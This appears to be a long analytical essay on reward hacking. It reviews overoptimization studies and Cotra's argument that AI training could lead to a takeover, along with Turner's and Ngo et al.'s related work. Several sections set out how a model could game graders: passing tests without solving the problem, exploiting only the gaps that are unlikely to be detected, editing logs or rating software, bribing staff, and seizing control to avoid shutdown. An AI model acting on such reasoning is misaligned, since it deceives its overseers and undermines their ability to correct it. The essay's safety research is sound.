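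The researchers acknowledged that this success was limited, because anyone can check a short summary by reading the original text. The forecasters worried about work that nobody on the project could check so easily, and no experiment at the time had a capable model doing such work for human graders.

### Learned graders

A network that predicts human judgments can go wrong even if the judgments are sound. Christiano and colleagues found this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, the resulting system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Clips of early play had taught the network only part of what people wanted, and it got no corrections once the play changed. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training.

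Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models that summarize Reddit posts. After moderate training on a reward model, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters produced summaries that people preferred to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated examples. The reward also included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, partly to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

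The researchers then gradually weakened the penalty to test the effect of stronger optimization. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the reward model predicted further improvement. With the weakest penalty, its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Length was one of its weak points. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

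The study also includes a rare direct comparison between a learned grader and a programmed one, ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. The researchers generated many summaries, kept the one that scored best, and asked people to judge it. Under ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than under any of the reward models. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 50% of the time, no better than chance. This was the most relevant result on language models for the view, in 2022, that human feedback was flawed but safer than a formula. However, it concerns a crude formula and a task for which no exact check exists.

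Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality rises and then falls as a model is optimized against an imperfect grader in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

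They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small grader picks one. In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores change the language model itself. The gold score *R* fitted a simple formula in each case:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d*, the distance from the starting model, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The coefficient α describes how fast the true score rises early on, and β describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both depend on the grader and the optimization method, so α differs between the two formulas. *R* is zero at the start.

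For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With 1,000 answers to choose from, it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, and its square root, *d*, is about 2.43. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The true score peaks at 1.00 when *d* = α/(2β) = 2, which takes only about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, *d* is 3.16 and the true score falls to 0.66, even though the small grader's score for the chosen answer keeps rising.

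Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. The formula describes averages, though, and results for a single question can vary a lot. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small grader scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100, its top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

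Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in the true score to answers unlike those the grader had learned from. For example, a grader might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. Under ordinary assumptions, random error in the grader can't explain why the true score falls instead of just levelling off. If a grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally, then half of any gain in the score is real, and more optimization still helps.

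Larger graders had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at nearly the same distance for both. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks often exploited a flawed formula more. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that testing only two sizes was a limitation. Still, in late 2022, the evidence that bigger models would exploit their graders more was stronger for toy traffic simulations than for language models.

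The setup left out two things that mattered to the forecasters, mistakes by the human judge and deliberate manipulation by the model. The gold model stood in for the human, and its scores were true by definition, so it could not be fooled. The study measured only the gap between the small grader and the gold model. Gao and colleagues called this their main limitation and gave the robot hand as an example of the error it missed. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

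According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that quality also rises and then falls when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Results and steps

Arguments for rewarding steps came before the experiments. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought argued that graders should judge the process because results are often unavailable. It can take decades to find out whether a long-range forecast or a policy was right, but a person can judge the short pieces of reasoning behind it. Their other argument was about safety. Developers can't write down everything they want from a result, so they use measures that don't fully separate good results from those that only seem good. If the easiest way to raise such a measure is to tamper with sensors or corrupt an institution, a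 capable enough system trained on it will eventually do so.

They were less sure that developers would take their advice. Training a whole system on a given measure can almost always improve its performance on that measure, and in computer vision and language processing this approach had beaten more structured designs. They suggested that advanced systems made of understandable parts could keep themselves understandable by making sure each part kept a clear job. One skeptical reader asked why a company would resist the pressure to train for the result. Another questioned whether a complicated procedure is easier to understand than a system with a known target, and thought that people's limited time might be better spent on describing the target well.

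In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared models on grade-school math and found bad reasoning at a rate of 19.8% for the answer-rewarded model and 11.4% for the imitating one. The gap is noisy because both figures rest on 200 problems per model and two raters, who often disagreed. But the answer-rewarded model has the higher rate whether a solution counts as faulty only when both raters object (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one does (31.7% against 18.0%).

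The researchers also trained models against reward models, so one experiment included both a learned grader and an exact check. For each problem, a model wrote 96 solutions. In one version, a program kept the solutions with the right answer, and the model trained on those. In another, the model trained on the solution that a reward model scored highest. In a third, a reward model trained on people's labels chose the best of 96 candidates at every step. In all the versions below, a reward model also helped choose among solutions at test time.

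| Starting model | What the training rewarded | Wrong final answers | Bad reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in its prompt | Right answer, checked by a program | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples in its prompt | Score from a reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Score from a reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
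| Imitation of human solutions | Score for each step from a reward model trained on people's labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The exact check did worst on both counts, although it never marked a wrong answer as right. The reward model in the second row was trained only on that same check, yet it cut bad reasoning by more than half. Uesato and colleagues think recognizing sound steps was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer itself, so it learned to grade reasoning without being explicitly trained to.

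This looks like the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found, which was that optimizing against a learned grader eventually made results worse. The pressure here was probably much milder. Choosing among 96 solutions is much weaker selection than choosing among 60,000, and in the second row the researchers retrained the reward model after every round. Math is also a forgiving subject. The researchers warned that in other fields bad behavior may be what earns a high rating, as when manipulating users makes them report more satisfaction.

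They accordingly recommended rewarding results where a reliable and complete measure exists, and rewarding steps otherwise. In chip design, for instance, one can measure power use and area, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. The distrust of programmed rewards in 2022 was thus strongest where the program measured only part of what people cared about, and it did not extend to every automatic check.

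In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported a different result on harder competition problems: a reward model trained on step labels picked out right answers more reliably than one trained on final answers. Grading steps therefore improved the answers as well as the reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues gave a further reason for rewarding steps, citing Cotra's essay. A system rewarded for users' overall satisfaction gains reward by changing what users want, and a more powerful one might do so by seizing control of the feedback. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for changing their opinions later, so training doesn't favor such actions. Developers could also watch for tampering and penalize it, but this works only for tampering that people can detect. Grade-school math couldn't test any of this, because the models could only write out solutions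 and had no way to influence their graders.

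## Whether "human evaluators" stood for any fallible grader

By mid-2022, researchers had collected dozens of cases of programmed rewards going wrong but had little evidence about human graders. Cotra still wrote mostly about people. In nearly all her examples of the training game, a human evaluator believes something false, responds to charm or overlooks a harm. If her argument depends on the evaluators being human, it has little bearing on a model that cheats on a software test, but it covers that case if they are just her example of graders that make mistakes.

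### Why Cotra argued about people

Cotra's stated reason, in her footnote on the term "human feedback", was that researchers disagreed about its dangers, while many already agreed that fully automated signals were dangerous. She agreed that adding human feedback was an improvement but didn't think it was enough.

Other parts of her essay fit this explanation. As evidence that models find unintended ways to get reward, she cites Pan and colleagues' study and Krakovna and colleagues' list, both mainly about programmed rewards. She notes that researchers who weren't worried about a takeover found such cases comforting, because techniques like human feedback had easily corrected them. She was arguing that human feedback would fail as a fix for bad automated rewards.

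In a LessWrong comment, Cotra adds that people worried about safety had themselves promoted human feedback. They wanted to move AI companies away from easy automated rewards. They also needed human feedback to work well before they could test more ambitious methods that build on it, and they wanted a realistic baseline for comparison.

None of this predicts that models would game human raters first or most often. Suppose a doctor in the 1960s wrote a pamphlet on the dangers of filtered cigarettes because readers already accepted that unfiltered ones were harmful. The doctor would not be predicting that people who smoked filtered cigarettes would get sick first. If anything, Cotra's ranking suggests the opposite, since she considered automated signals riskier.

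The ranking isn't a forecast about automated checks either. How often models game each kind of grader depends on how much of the training that grader covers, how often it errs and how easily a model can find the errors. Cotra estimated none of these. She expected human feedback to be especially important in training, so models could have gamed human raters more often than automated checks even if the human raters were better graders.

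Her stated reason also doesn't guarantee that the argument is general, because a writer can pick the disputed case and then defend it with considerations that apply only to that case. Testing this requires checking each step of the argument with other graders in place of the human evaluators.

### The argument in five premises

Cotra doesn't number her premises, but her case that training leads to a takeover needs roughly these five:

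1. In some training episodes, violating the designers' intent earns more reward than respecting it.
2. The model can tell which episodes these are.
3. Training favors a policy that exploits them over one that is always honest.
4. Fixing the grader's mistakes changes the best exploit but leaves the incentive in place.
5. The strategy carries over into deployment, where it eventually means taking control.

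The table shows how the premises about intent, knowledge and repairs might apply to her human evaluator and to four replacements. Most of the examples for the replacements are not hers.

| Grader | How violating intent can pay | What the model has to know | What an obvious repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | A true answer contradicts what the evaluator believes | The evaluator's beliefs and biases | The blind spots of better-informed evaluators |
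| Test suite | Code returns the expected outputs without solving the problem | Which inputs the tests try | Inputs that the new tests also miss |
| Proof checker | The model proves a weaker statement than the designers meant | How the formal statement differs from the intended one | Very little, if people write the statement and get it right |
| Profit figure | The model causes harm that costs the company nothing | What the accounts leave out | Harms that nobody has put a price on |
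| Model judge | The judge prefers a confident answer to a correct one | The judge's habits | New errors in the retrained judge |

### When violating intent pays

Cotra gives three groups of examples in which an episode rewards the wrong thing. In the first, the evaluators have their facts wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding what it knew about heliocentrism or natural selection. She thinks it would be very surprising if Magma's engineers had no comparable errors, and a footnote adds that Magma may also have to please customers. In the second, evaluators respond to charm, as people do when they tip a friendly barista. In the third, they underestimate harms because those harms are delayed (the cost of a subprime loan), rare (a financial crisis) or spread thinly (air pollution). For example, Alex might make Magma's supply chain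 more efficient from day to day but more fragile in a rare crunch.

The examples of underestimated harm also apply when the grader isn't a person. A profit figure leaves out harm from air pollution unless someone charges the company for it, and a test suite misses failures on rare inputs that nobody thought to test. The error is larger than with human evaluators, who give such harms at least some weight.

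The factual errors also carry over to some extent. If those churchmen had written an answer key for a machine to mark with, it would have rejected heliocentrism just as they did. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy similarly argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether hand-written or trained, often mix what people want with their possibly mistaken beliefs about how to get it. Charm, however, requires a grader that reacts to presentation, so it might work on a model judge but not on a test suite.

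Replacing a human evaluator with an automated one also changes how often a model can gain from dishonesty. One reader on LessWrong suspected that honest and reward-seeking behavior would differ only through rare accidents or mistakes by the operators. Cotra replied that in basically every complex episode, a model could do a little better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright. This is plausible for a business plan, which better presentation nearly always helps, but less so for code that already passes every test, because cheating can't raise its score. A test suite therefore probably offers fewer opportunities to gain from cheating than a human reader does, though each may be worth more.

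### Whether the model can tell

Cotra expected Alex to know a great deal about both human evaluators and automated rewards.

In some respects, a program is easier for a model to learn about than a human grader. It gives the same submission the same score every time, so a model that finds a flaw can rely on it. A model that can open the test files also has the grader's complete rules, which nobody has for a human. Hidden tests prevent the model from seeing those rules, and knowing a sound proof checker's rules doesn't help the model prove a false statement.

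In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra considers making the human graders less predictable, for instance by having Alex talk to a Democrat while a Republican evaluates its answers. She accepts that Alex might often manipulate people less if it couldn't tell who was grading. But it could look for clues about the grader, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone. A company that varies its hidden tests uses the same defense, and the model can also look for clues about what programmers usually test.

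She also discusses traps, in which researchers give Alex an apparent chance to tamper with its scores and penalize it for trying. She worries that Alex might come to understand computer hardware better than anyone at Magma. If it then found a security flaw that only this knowledge revealed, it could be fairly sure that nobody had planted the flaw as a trap. The argument applies equally whether the scores come from people or programs.

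### How much exploiting pays

Suppose a company trains a model on 100 coding tasks, with one point for each submission that passes a check. An honest model solves 70 and says it failed on the other 30. In 10 of those 30, the check has a gap that lets an incorrect submission pass. A model that solves the same 70 tasks and exploits all 10 gaps gets 80 points. Both models have done the same useful work, but training favors the one with 80.

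This calculation does not depend on the kind of grader. The gaps could be inputs that a test suite omits or bugs that a tired reviewer does not look for.

Graders also reject good work, which is what happens to the honest astronomer in Cotra's example about the Church. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 5 of the honest model's 70 solutions, because a test expects the wrong output or a reviewer has a mistaken belief. The exploiting model gives the grader what it expects and gets those 5 points as well. The scores are now 65 and 80. In general, if the model can get *e* failures accepted, and can rescue *f* correct solutions by changing them to suit the grader's mistake, exploiting is worth

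*e* + *f*

points more than honesty. A grader's accuracy on ordinary work can be a poor guide to *e*. A test suite might judge 99% of honest submissions correctly and still have 10 gaps for a model that looks for them.

Penalties make it important for the model to know its grader. In the version with scores of 70 and 80, suppose a model loses 9 points whenever someone discovers an exploit. The chance of discovery is 2% in six of the ten gaps and 50% in the other four. Exploiting one of the six safer gaps gains 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8 points on average, while exploiting one of the four riskier ones loses 4. A model that exploits all ten expects 70 + 4.8 − 16 = 58.8 points, fewer than the honest model. A model that can tell the gaps apart exploits only the six and expects 74.8. Cotra's argument therefore depends on situational awareness, because with penalties like these a model gains from cheating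 only if it can tell which exploits are likely to be discovered.

### Ties and near-ties

If the check has no exploitable errors, both models get 70 points. Cotra considers this case and writes that honesty can tie with the training game only if Alex never meets a situation in training where it could see that dishonesty would score higher. Even then, honesty would only tie, so it would be unclear which strategy Alex would develop. She still thinks the training game is more likely, but she doesn't argue for this, saying that defending it is beyond the essay's scope.

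Near-ties in reward are more realistic, and Cotra's reasoning about them depends more on the graders being human. Some researchers thought training might favor honesty because it is simpler than keeping up a lie. In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra allows that this effect might win out if honesty earned almost as much reward. But she expected honesty to earn significantly less because humans have large blind spots and biases. Her argument that training would favor exploitation therefore requires a grader with fairly large errors, and she uses human weakness to show that the errors are large.

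A test suite for difficult programming work could easily be as bad as human evaluators. The argument that honesty is simpler than deception may also be weaker for code, because a model that makes a program return the expected outputs doesn't have to maintain a second, false picture of the world, and the fake program may well be shorter than a real solution. A proof checker with the right statement to check, however, would leave almost nothing to exploit, so the forecasts' argument would give little reason to expect cheating on those tasks.

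Checking some tasks exactly doesn't fix the checks on the others. If the company adds 900 theorem-proving tasks with no gaps, the exploiting model's advantage falls from 10 points in 100 to 10 points in 1,000. But in the ten coding tasks with gaps, the exploit still earns a point each time, and training still strengthens it.

Cotra treated the gap as something developers could narrow. When a LessWrong reader suggested that a clever way of allocating rewards might bring truthfulness close to the best possible score, she agreed that the problem didn't look obviously impossible. She suggested asking questions on which people are confident, giving evaluators AI assistants, and checking whether different versions of the model agree. She still expected some gap to remain.

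### Fixing the grader

In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra goes through the fixes a company would probably try first, including better-informed evaluators. In a deliberately exaggerated version, Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders grade its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders grade it, and so on. The hope is that Alex learns to always be honest in case someone wiser is checking. But the series has to end with the most thoughtful people the company can hire, and Alex can act as if those people were always grading it. Even they can reward wrong answers, just as the brightest scholars available to the medieval Church would have rewarded the wrong astronomy.

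A company that adds tests to a suite is in a similar position. Each test may close a gap, but a model that looks for gaps only has to get past the most thorough suite the company can afford. If the company discovers cheating later and lowers the old rewards, Cotra expects the model to aim for the final recorded reward, after all corrections. This expectation doesn't depend on who or what assigned the original score.

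She considered demanding decisive evidence the most effective fix. Alex might have to supply an easily checkable proof of a theorem, or demonstrate a physical effect it claims to have discovered. She conceded that this would probably work well in math and physics, where such evidence is unusually easy to get, but she didn't expect it to work in policy, economics, sociology or parts of biology, where evaluators have to weigh softer arguments and even a rigorous study can fit several conclusions.

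This concession is good evidence that Cotra was worried about grading errors, not about the graders being human. Humans may still be checking the proofs in her example, but she is less worried because they are much harder to fool. An automated checker that made equally few errors should reassure her for the same reason.

She doesn't say whether software belongs with math or with the soft evidence she distrusted. Code looks like math, but a typical test suite is closer to soft evidence because it covers only some inputs. A formal proof about code is only as good as its specification, and she doesn't discuss what happens when the specification is wrong.

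Cotra treats model judges in a similar way. In a footnote, she calls them the most important possible exception to her view that more realistic scenarios would end up much the same. If the world already had many models almost as intelligent as Alex, they might supervise it better than people could. But she thinks it would be far from straightforward to turn this into a reliable method, and it's unclear how much time anyone would have to try. Another footnote mentions rewarding copies of Alex for exposing each other's lies, which she says would also need significant caution. In both cases, she is concerned with whether the grader would catch the deception, and she doesn't treat it as safe just because it isn't human.

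### Reward as a goal

Cotra's premise about deployment is harder to apply to other graders. If Alex keeps maximizing reward after release, as people lose track of what its copies do, it will eventually get more reward by seizing whatever determines its reward than by pleasing people. Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalizing well, because it would be applying what it learned in training to a new situation.

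The last step doesn't require a human grader, since Alex could take over the datacenter and edit the recorded number. But what Alex learned before then may depend on whether humans graded it. A model rewarded for deceiving people in training is practicing a skill that would help it take control from them, while a model rewarded for returning expected outputs may learn only a bad programming habit.

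People disagree even about how widespread that habit is. In a forum discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant described behavior that earns reward in almost all training on verifiable rewards but would be unworkable in almost all ordinary use. Another replied that models do often reward hack in everyday coding. If so, the cheating carries over from training to use, but it is still the same kind of cheating, which is very different from seizing a datacenter.

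Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published the same month as Cotra's essay, questions whether training produces models that care about reward at all. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to put the trash away, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Training doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they weren't part of that process. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to want it pressed.

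Turner raised the same objection in the comments on Cotra's essay. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about what Alex would value. Her claim about behavior was that training would select a strategy of working out how to get the most reward over one of always doing the nice thing. Models with many different motives could follow the first strategy. Turner pressed her on why training would select that strategy, and pointed out that some neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward system but don't do it to themselves.

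Turner's essay also answers the argument from selection. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward selects for reaching red objects too. High reward therefore doesn't show which of these the agent cares about. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but most people want other things. Cotra uses the same comparison in her essay and accepts that Alex's motives may be very different from a desire for reward.

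Turner's example assumes a grader that never errs, because reward and goal always coincide. In the coding example, they differ in ten tasks. A model that aims for reward gets 80 points, and so does a model that aims only to make checks pass, without considering reward. A model that aims to do the work gets 70. Selection by score treats the first two the same, so Turner is right that one can't infer a desire for reward. But it favors both over the model that aims to do the work, and Cotra's claim about behavior in training requires only that. This holds for any grader with exploitable errors.

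Turner's objection is a bigger problem for the premise about deployment, because a model whose only goal is to pass checks has no obvious reason to take over a datacenter. For such cases, Cotra argues separately that the copies of Alex, whatever their goals, could probably achieve more of them if humans could no longer retrain them or shut them down. That argument doesn't depend on graders, so replacing the human evaluator doesn't affect it. If Alex learns only to pass checks, the prediction of a takeover rests mostly on this argument.

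Both writers also describe conditions that make a general interest in reward more likely. In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra argues that a model will do better by working out how to maximize reward than by following simple habits if it keeps meeting unfamiliar, tricky episodes. Turner allows that if an agent trains on tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, training may reinforce thoughts about reward in every task, but each specialized skill only in its own. He also admits that he hadn't analyzed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Cotra thought such a model might start maximizing reward almost immediately, because it would already have learned about reinforcement learning in pretraining.

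Alex meets both conditions because it is pretrained and its tasks are very diverse. Mixing graders may strengthen the effect, because a test suite, a profit figure and a human reader have little in common except that they all produce reward. The premise about deployment is therefore more plausible for a training run with many kinds of grader than for one where the model only writes code for test suites.

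Another LessWrong reader offered a Go-playing program as a counterexample, arguing that reinforcement learning would be unlikely to make it think about hacking its computer, because that would waste computation it could spend on the game. The reader later withdrew the comment, but it shows that the argument depends on what a model can do as well as on who grades it. The rules of Go determine the winner exactly, and the program can only place stones, so it has nothing to exploit and does at least as well by staying within the rules. A coding model that can edit the test files does have something to exploit.

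### What needs a person

Some of Cotra's examples don't really apply to an automated grader. Political bias can enter one only through whoever wrote the answers or supplied the training data. Flattery and appeals to sympathy might work on a model judge that learned from people's ratings. Cotra also imagines Alex eventually showing people invented records until they live in something like *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose whole world is staged for television, or taking hostages to make them enter high rewards. Coercion works only on someone who can be afraid, so if software assigned the rewards, Alex would have little use for hostages unless they had the passwords to that software.

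Cotra acknowledges that she had simplified by assuming that designated humans control Alex's reward. In the appendix on Cold Takes with the heading "Security holes", she points out that a series of operations on Magma's servers actually produces and records the reward, and each may have weaknesses. She describes several ways for Alex to exploit them:

- editing the logs of its actions before evaluators see them, for example to correct a prediction that turned out wrong
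- producing text that looks like routine instructions to contractors and tells them to enter a thumbs-up as an attention check
- changing the evaluation software so that it records a thumbs-down as a thumbs-up
- bribing a Magma employee, perhaps with good ideas that would earn the employee a promotion

All four involve people, who read the logs, use the rating software or are the target of a bribe. But changing what the software records makes the evaluator's judgment irrelevant, and the same tampering would work on a score from a test suite.

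Cotra was unsure how often Alex would do such things in the laboratory and considered them more speculative than softer manipulation. People would find them much more alarming and might later punish them severely, and good security could make opportunities rare. But if Alex tried such an exploit even once as an experiment, the high reward would immediately strengthen whatever had led it to try.

The cheating that later became familiar, in which a model returns the expected outputs for known tests, falls between these two kinds of exploit. The model hasn't deceived a human judge in that episode or broken into anything, and the test suite ran as its author wrote it. The appendix has no example of this. Since Cotra counts people who write reward code among the designated humans, one could describe the model as exploiting a programmer's ignorance, but half a sentence in a footnote is weak support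 for that reading.

### The logic and the illustrations

In Cotra's argument about training, "human evaluators" can stand for any grader whose errors a capable model can find and exploit, including test suites, profit figures and model judges. An almost exact proof checker doesn't qualify, and Cotra's concession about math suggests she would have agreed. The step from training to takeover is less general because it depends on either training varied enough to teach a broad interest in reward, or her separate argument that almost any motive would lead Alex to seek control. Cotra also explains why she says so little about automated rewards, which suggests that she included them without arguing about them, rather than mentioning them only in passing.

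Her illustrations are much narrower, since almost all the manipulation in them is aimed at people. A reader in 2022 who used them to predict what cheating would look like would have watched for flattery, convenient falsehoods and hidden harms, but would have had little reason to check whether a program that passed its tests did anything beyond passing them.

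## How the Ngo, Chan and Mindermann paper described rewards, version by version

Ngo modeled his August 2022 report on Cotra's scenario and, like her, included automated rewards. He and his co-authors revised the text several times up to 2025 and changed how they described the reward. By 2024 the main text described only human feedback, so someone who read just that version could reasonably conclude that the paper was about AI systems fooling human raters.

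### The setup

| Date | Place in the text | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, Ngo's forum post | List of features of the training process | "a combination of human feedback and automated evaluations" |
| December 2022, with Chan and Mindermann | Endnote | Hard-coded reward functions, plus reward functions learned from human feedback |
| After GPT-4's release in March 2023 | Endnote | Functions learned from human feedback "and potentially hard-coded reward functions" |
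| 2024, ICLR version | Main text | "a reward function learned from human feedback" |
| March 2025 revision | Description of the setup | Human feedback, "potentially combined with other reward signals" |

In the forum post, Ngo doesn't define "automated evaluations". The phrase could cover a game score, a test suite or another AI model that grades answers. He may well have meant to include AI graders, because later in the post he recommends automating human supervision, for instance by training AI systems to evaluate each other.

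"Hard-coded reward functions" is a narrower term, covering only rewards that people program by hand, such as a game score or a test suite. A model that grades by following written instructions would be an automated evaluation, but it is neither hard-coded in this sense nor necessarily learned from human feedback.

The endnote describes a single neural network with several outputs. Developers first train one output to predict the next observation, using a large amount of data. They then use reinforcement learning to train two more, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward to expect. Training continues until the model is better than people at most of the tasks. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann credit Cotra for this picture.

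The main text of the 2024 version is simpler. It assumes that developers pretrain one large model and then train it with reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer-based tasks, using a reward function learned from human feedback. This sentence has an endnote, and the setup endnote that the researchers used after GPT-4 came out still includes hard-coded rewards. The researchers therefore narrowed the main text without dropping automated rewards from the paper. Their description requires human feedback and treats hard-coded rewards as optional, roughly as Cotra's did.

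Another endnote did become narrower. It discusses what it means for a network to have goals, and whether it could acquire them without any reinforcement learning. In a version that still used GPT-3 for its examples, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann wrote that for simplicity they would focus on training with "at least some" reinforcement learning. In a version with GPT-4 examples, they focused instead on reinforcement learning from human feedback, again for simplicity.

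Ngo, Chan and Mindermann complained that earlier writing was either too abstract or paid little attention to deep learning research. They wanted to tie their argument to methods that companies really used, so the paper naturally followed changes in training methods. They called reinforcement learning from human feedback the "cornerstone" of aligning the latest models, and named GPT-4, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, and ACT-1, a model from the company Adept, as systems whose training their setup drew on.

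The March 2025 wording fits this explanation because it mentions other rewards again in describing the setup. But it is vaguer than the 2022 wording, since "other reward signals" could mean a program, a measured result or another model's opinion.

### The example tasks

Every version gives hypothetical examples of rewards that go wrong in real work. Ngo's forum post has four, and the paper with Chan and Mindermann keeps three of them.

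| Task | What the model learns to value in the forum post | What it might do in the forum post | What it might do in the later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading stocks | Profitable trades | Manipulate the market illegally | Place fake orders or flood the exchange with orders |
| Scientific research | Compelling results | Falsify data | Falsify data or search for a lucky statistical result |
| Writing software | High user engagement | Design addictive interfaces | Design addictive interfaces or bias the figures on user feedback |
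| Talking to people | Human approval | Withhold bad news or play down mistakes | Not among the examples |

The three surviving examples all reward results, but they fail in two different ways. A trading model that manipulates the market deceives other traders, but it does make money, so the profit figure that determines its reward is accurate. An addictive app does have many users. In both cases the designers measured the right quantity correctly but should have cared about something else as well. In the third example, the model biases the feedback figures, so the measurement itself is false.

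The science example is less clear about who or what the grader is. "Novel scientific findings" have no obvious numerical measure, so someone has to decide what counts as one. A simple program could accept any result that passes a standard test of statistical significance, but the model could exploit that rule by p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting one that happens to work. If it runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A human reviewer who saw only the successful test would be just as likely to accept the false result.

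None of these examples involves a correctness check. The software example is the closest in subject, but its reward depends on how many people use the application, not on whether the code passes tests. A model could earn that reward with an addictive program that met its specification exactly. Like Cotra's list of signals after release, the examples are much clearer warnings of problems with outcome-based reward than of problems with using programs as graders.

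The wording of the examples also changed. In the forum post, Ngo describes models that are trained for a task and "learn to value" something, such as engagement. He uses them to show how a model might acquire a bad goal, and he doesn't specify the reward it receives in training. In the later version, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe models that are "rewarded for" making money or developing widely used applications. They became more explicit about outcome-based reward even though their main setup came to mention only human feedback.

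This seems inconsistent, because a reward function learned from human feedback doesn't directly measure profit or usage. Perhaps those figures come from the hard-coded rewards in the endnote. But the paper's introduction suggests another explanation. The researchers write there that human feedback rewards models for appearing harmless and ethical "while also maximizing useful outcomes", so they evidently thought human feedback could include high marks for good results. Cotra's 2021 financial adviser, which wins approval by making its customers money, would fit that description.

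The one example the researchers left out was the fourth, about human approval, which is odd because it would have suited the narrower setup best. In the forum post, Ngo had supported it with a footnote about GPT-3. When told that a reviewer believed in conspiracy theories and asked how it should answer a question about the first moon landing, GPT-3 chose the answer that people never landed there. The later paper still includes this result in an endnote, and it lists agreement with a supervisor's stated views, whether or not they are true, as one way for a model to exploit its graders.

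### Whether developers can reward results

The paper is less clear than Cotra's essay about how real-world results would get into training. In the essay, Magma keeps training Alex after release, while Ngo, Chan and Mindermann assume for simplicity that training ends before deployment. This assumption makes it easier to discuss what happens when a model encounters new situations, but harder to account for a reward that depends on how the model's real work turns out.

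Ngo, Chan and Mindermann address part of the problem in an endnote. They write that training a model by trial and error on very ambitious goals may be impractical because it could do damage before it was fully trained. They suggest that developers might instead train it on recorded data, often of human behavior, or give it broad instructions in ordinary language, neither of which requires letting an unfinished model trade on a real stock exchange.

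In a footnote to the forum post, Ngo wrote that he thought it would be simpler to give an AI system goals in terms of desirable outcomes than in terms of constraints, such as honesty or obedience. But he considered it impractical to evaluate outcomes directly when steering behavior over the long term, so developers would have to use constraints instead. They would then face what he called the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If developers penalize one bad tactic, a capable model can look for the most similar tactic they haven't penalized.

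Cotra expected nearly the opposite, that people would increasingly reward results as AI systems did more of the work. The two expectations are partly compatible, since quarterly profit is easy to measure while the effect of a policy over several decades is not. Still, Ngo's stock-market example shows that he thought outcome-based rewards were dangerous, but not that he expected developers to rely on them more and more.

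### Programmed rewards compared with human feedback

Like Cotra, Ngo considered human feedback an improvement on programmed rewards. He wrote that using hard-coded reward functions "on some tasks" makes it easy to encourage bad behavior by accident, and that human feedback avoids the most obvious mistakes but not all of them. The later paper also discusses hard-coded rewards first, saying that many systems trained on them learn to exploit them, sometimes through subtle flaws such as bugs in the training environment. It then gives cases in which human feedback failed too, including OpenAI's robot hand and the over-optimized summaries of Stiennon and colleagues.

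This comparison is about how obvious the mistakes are, not how much harm they do. If human feedback removes the obvious mistakes, the ones that remain will be harder to see, and developers may trust the model more than they should. The paper doesn't estimate how often a capable model would game each kind of reward. It also doesn't compare human judgment with a thorough automatic check, such as a proof checker, since the programmed rewards it mentions had flaws that simple systems could find.

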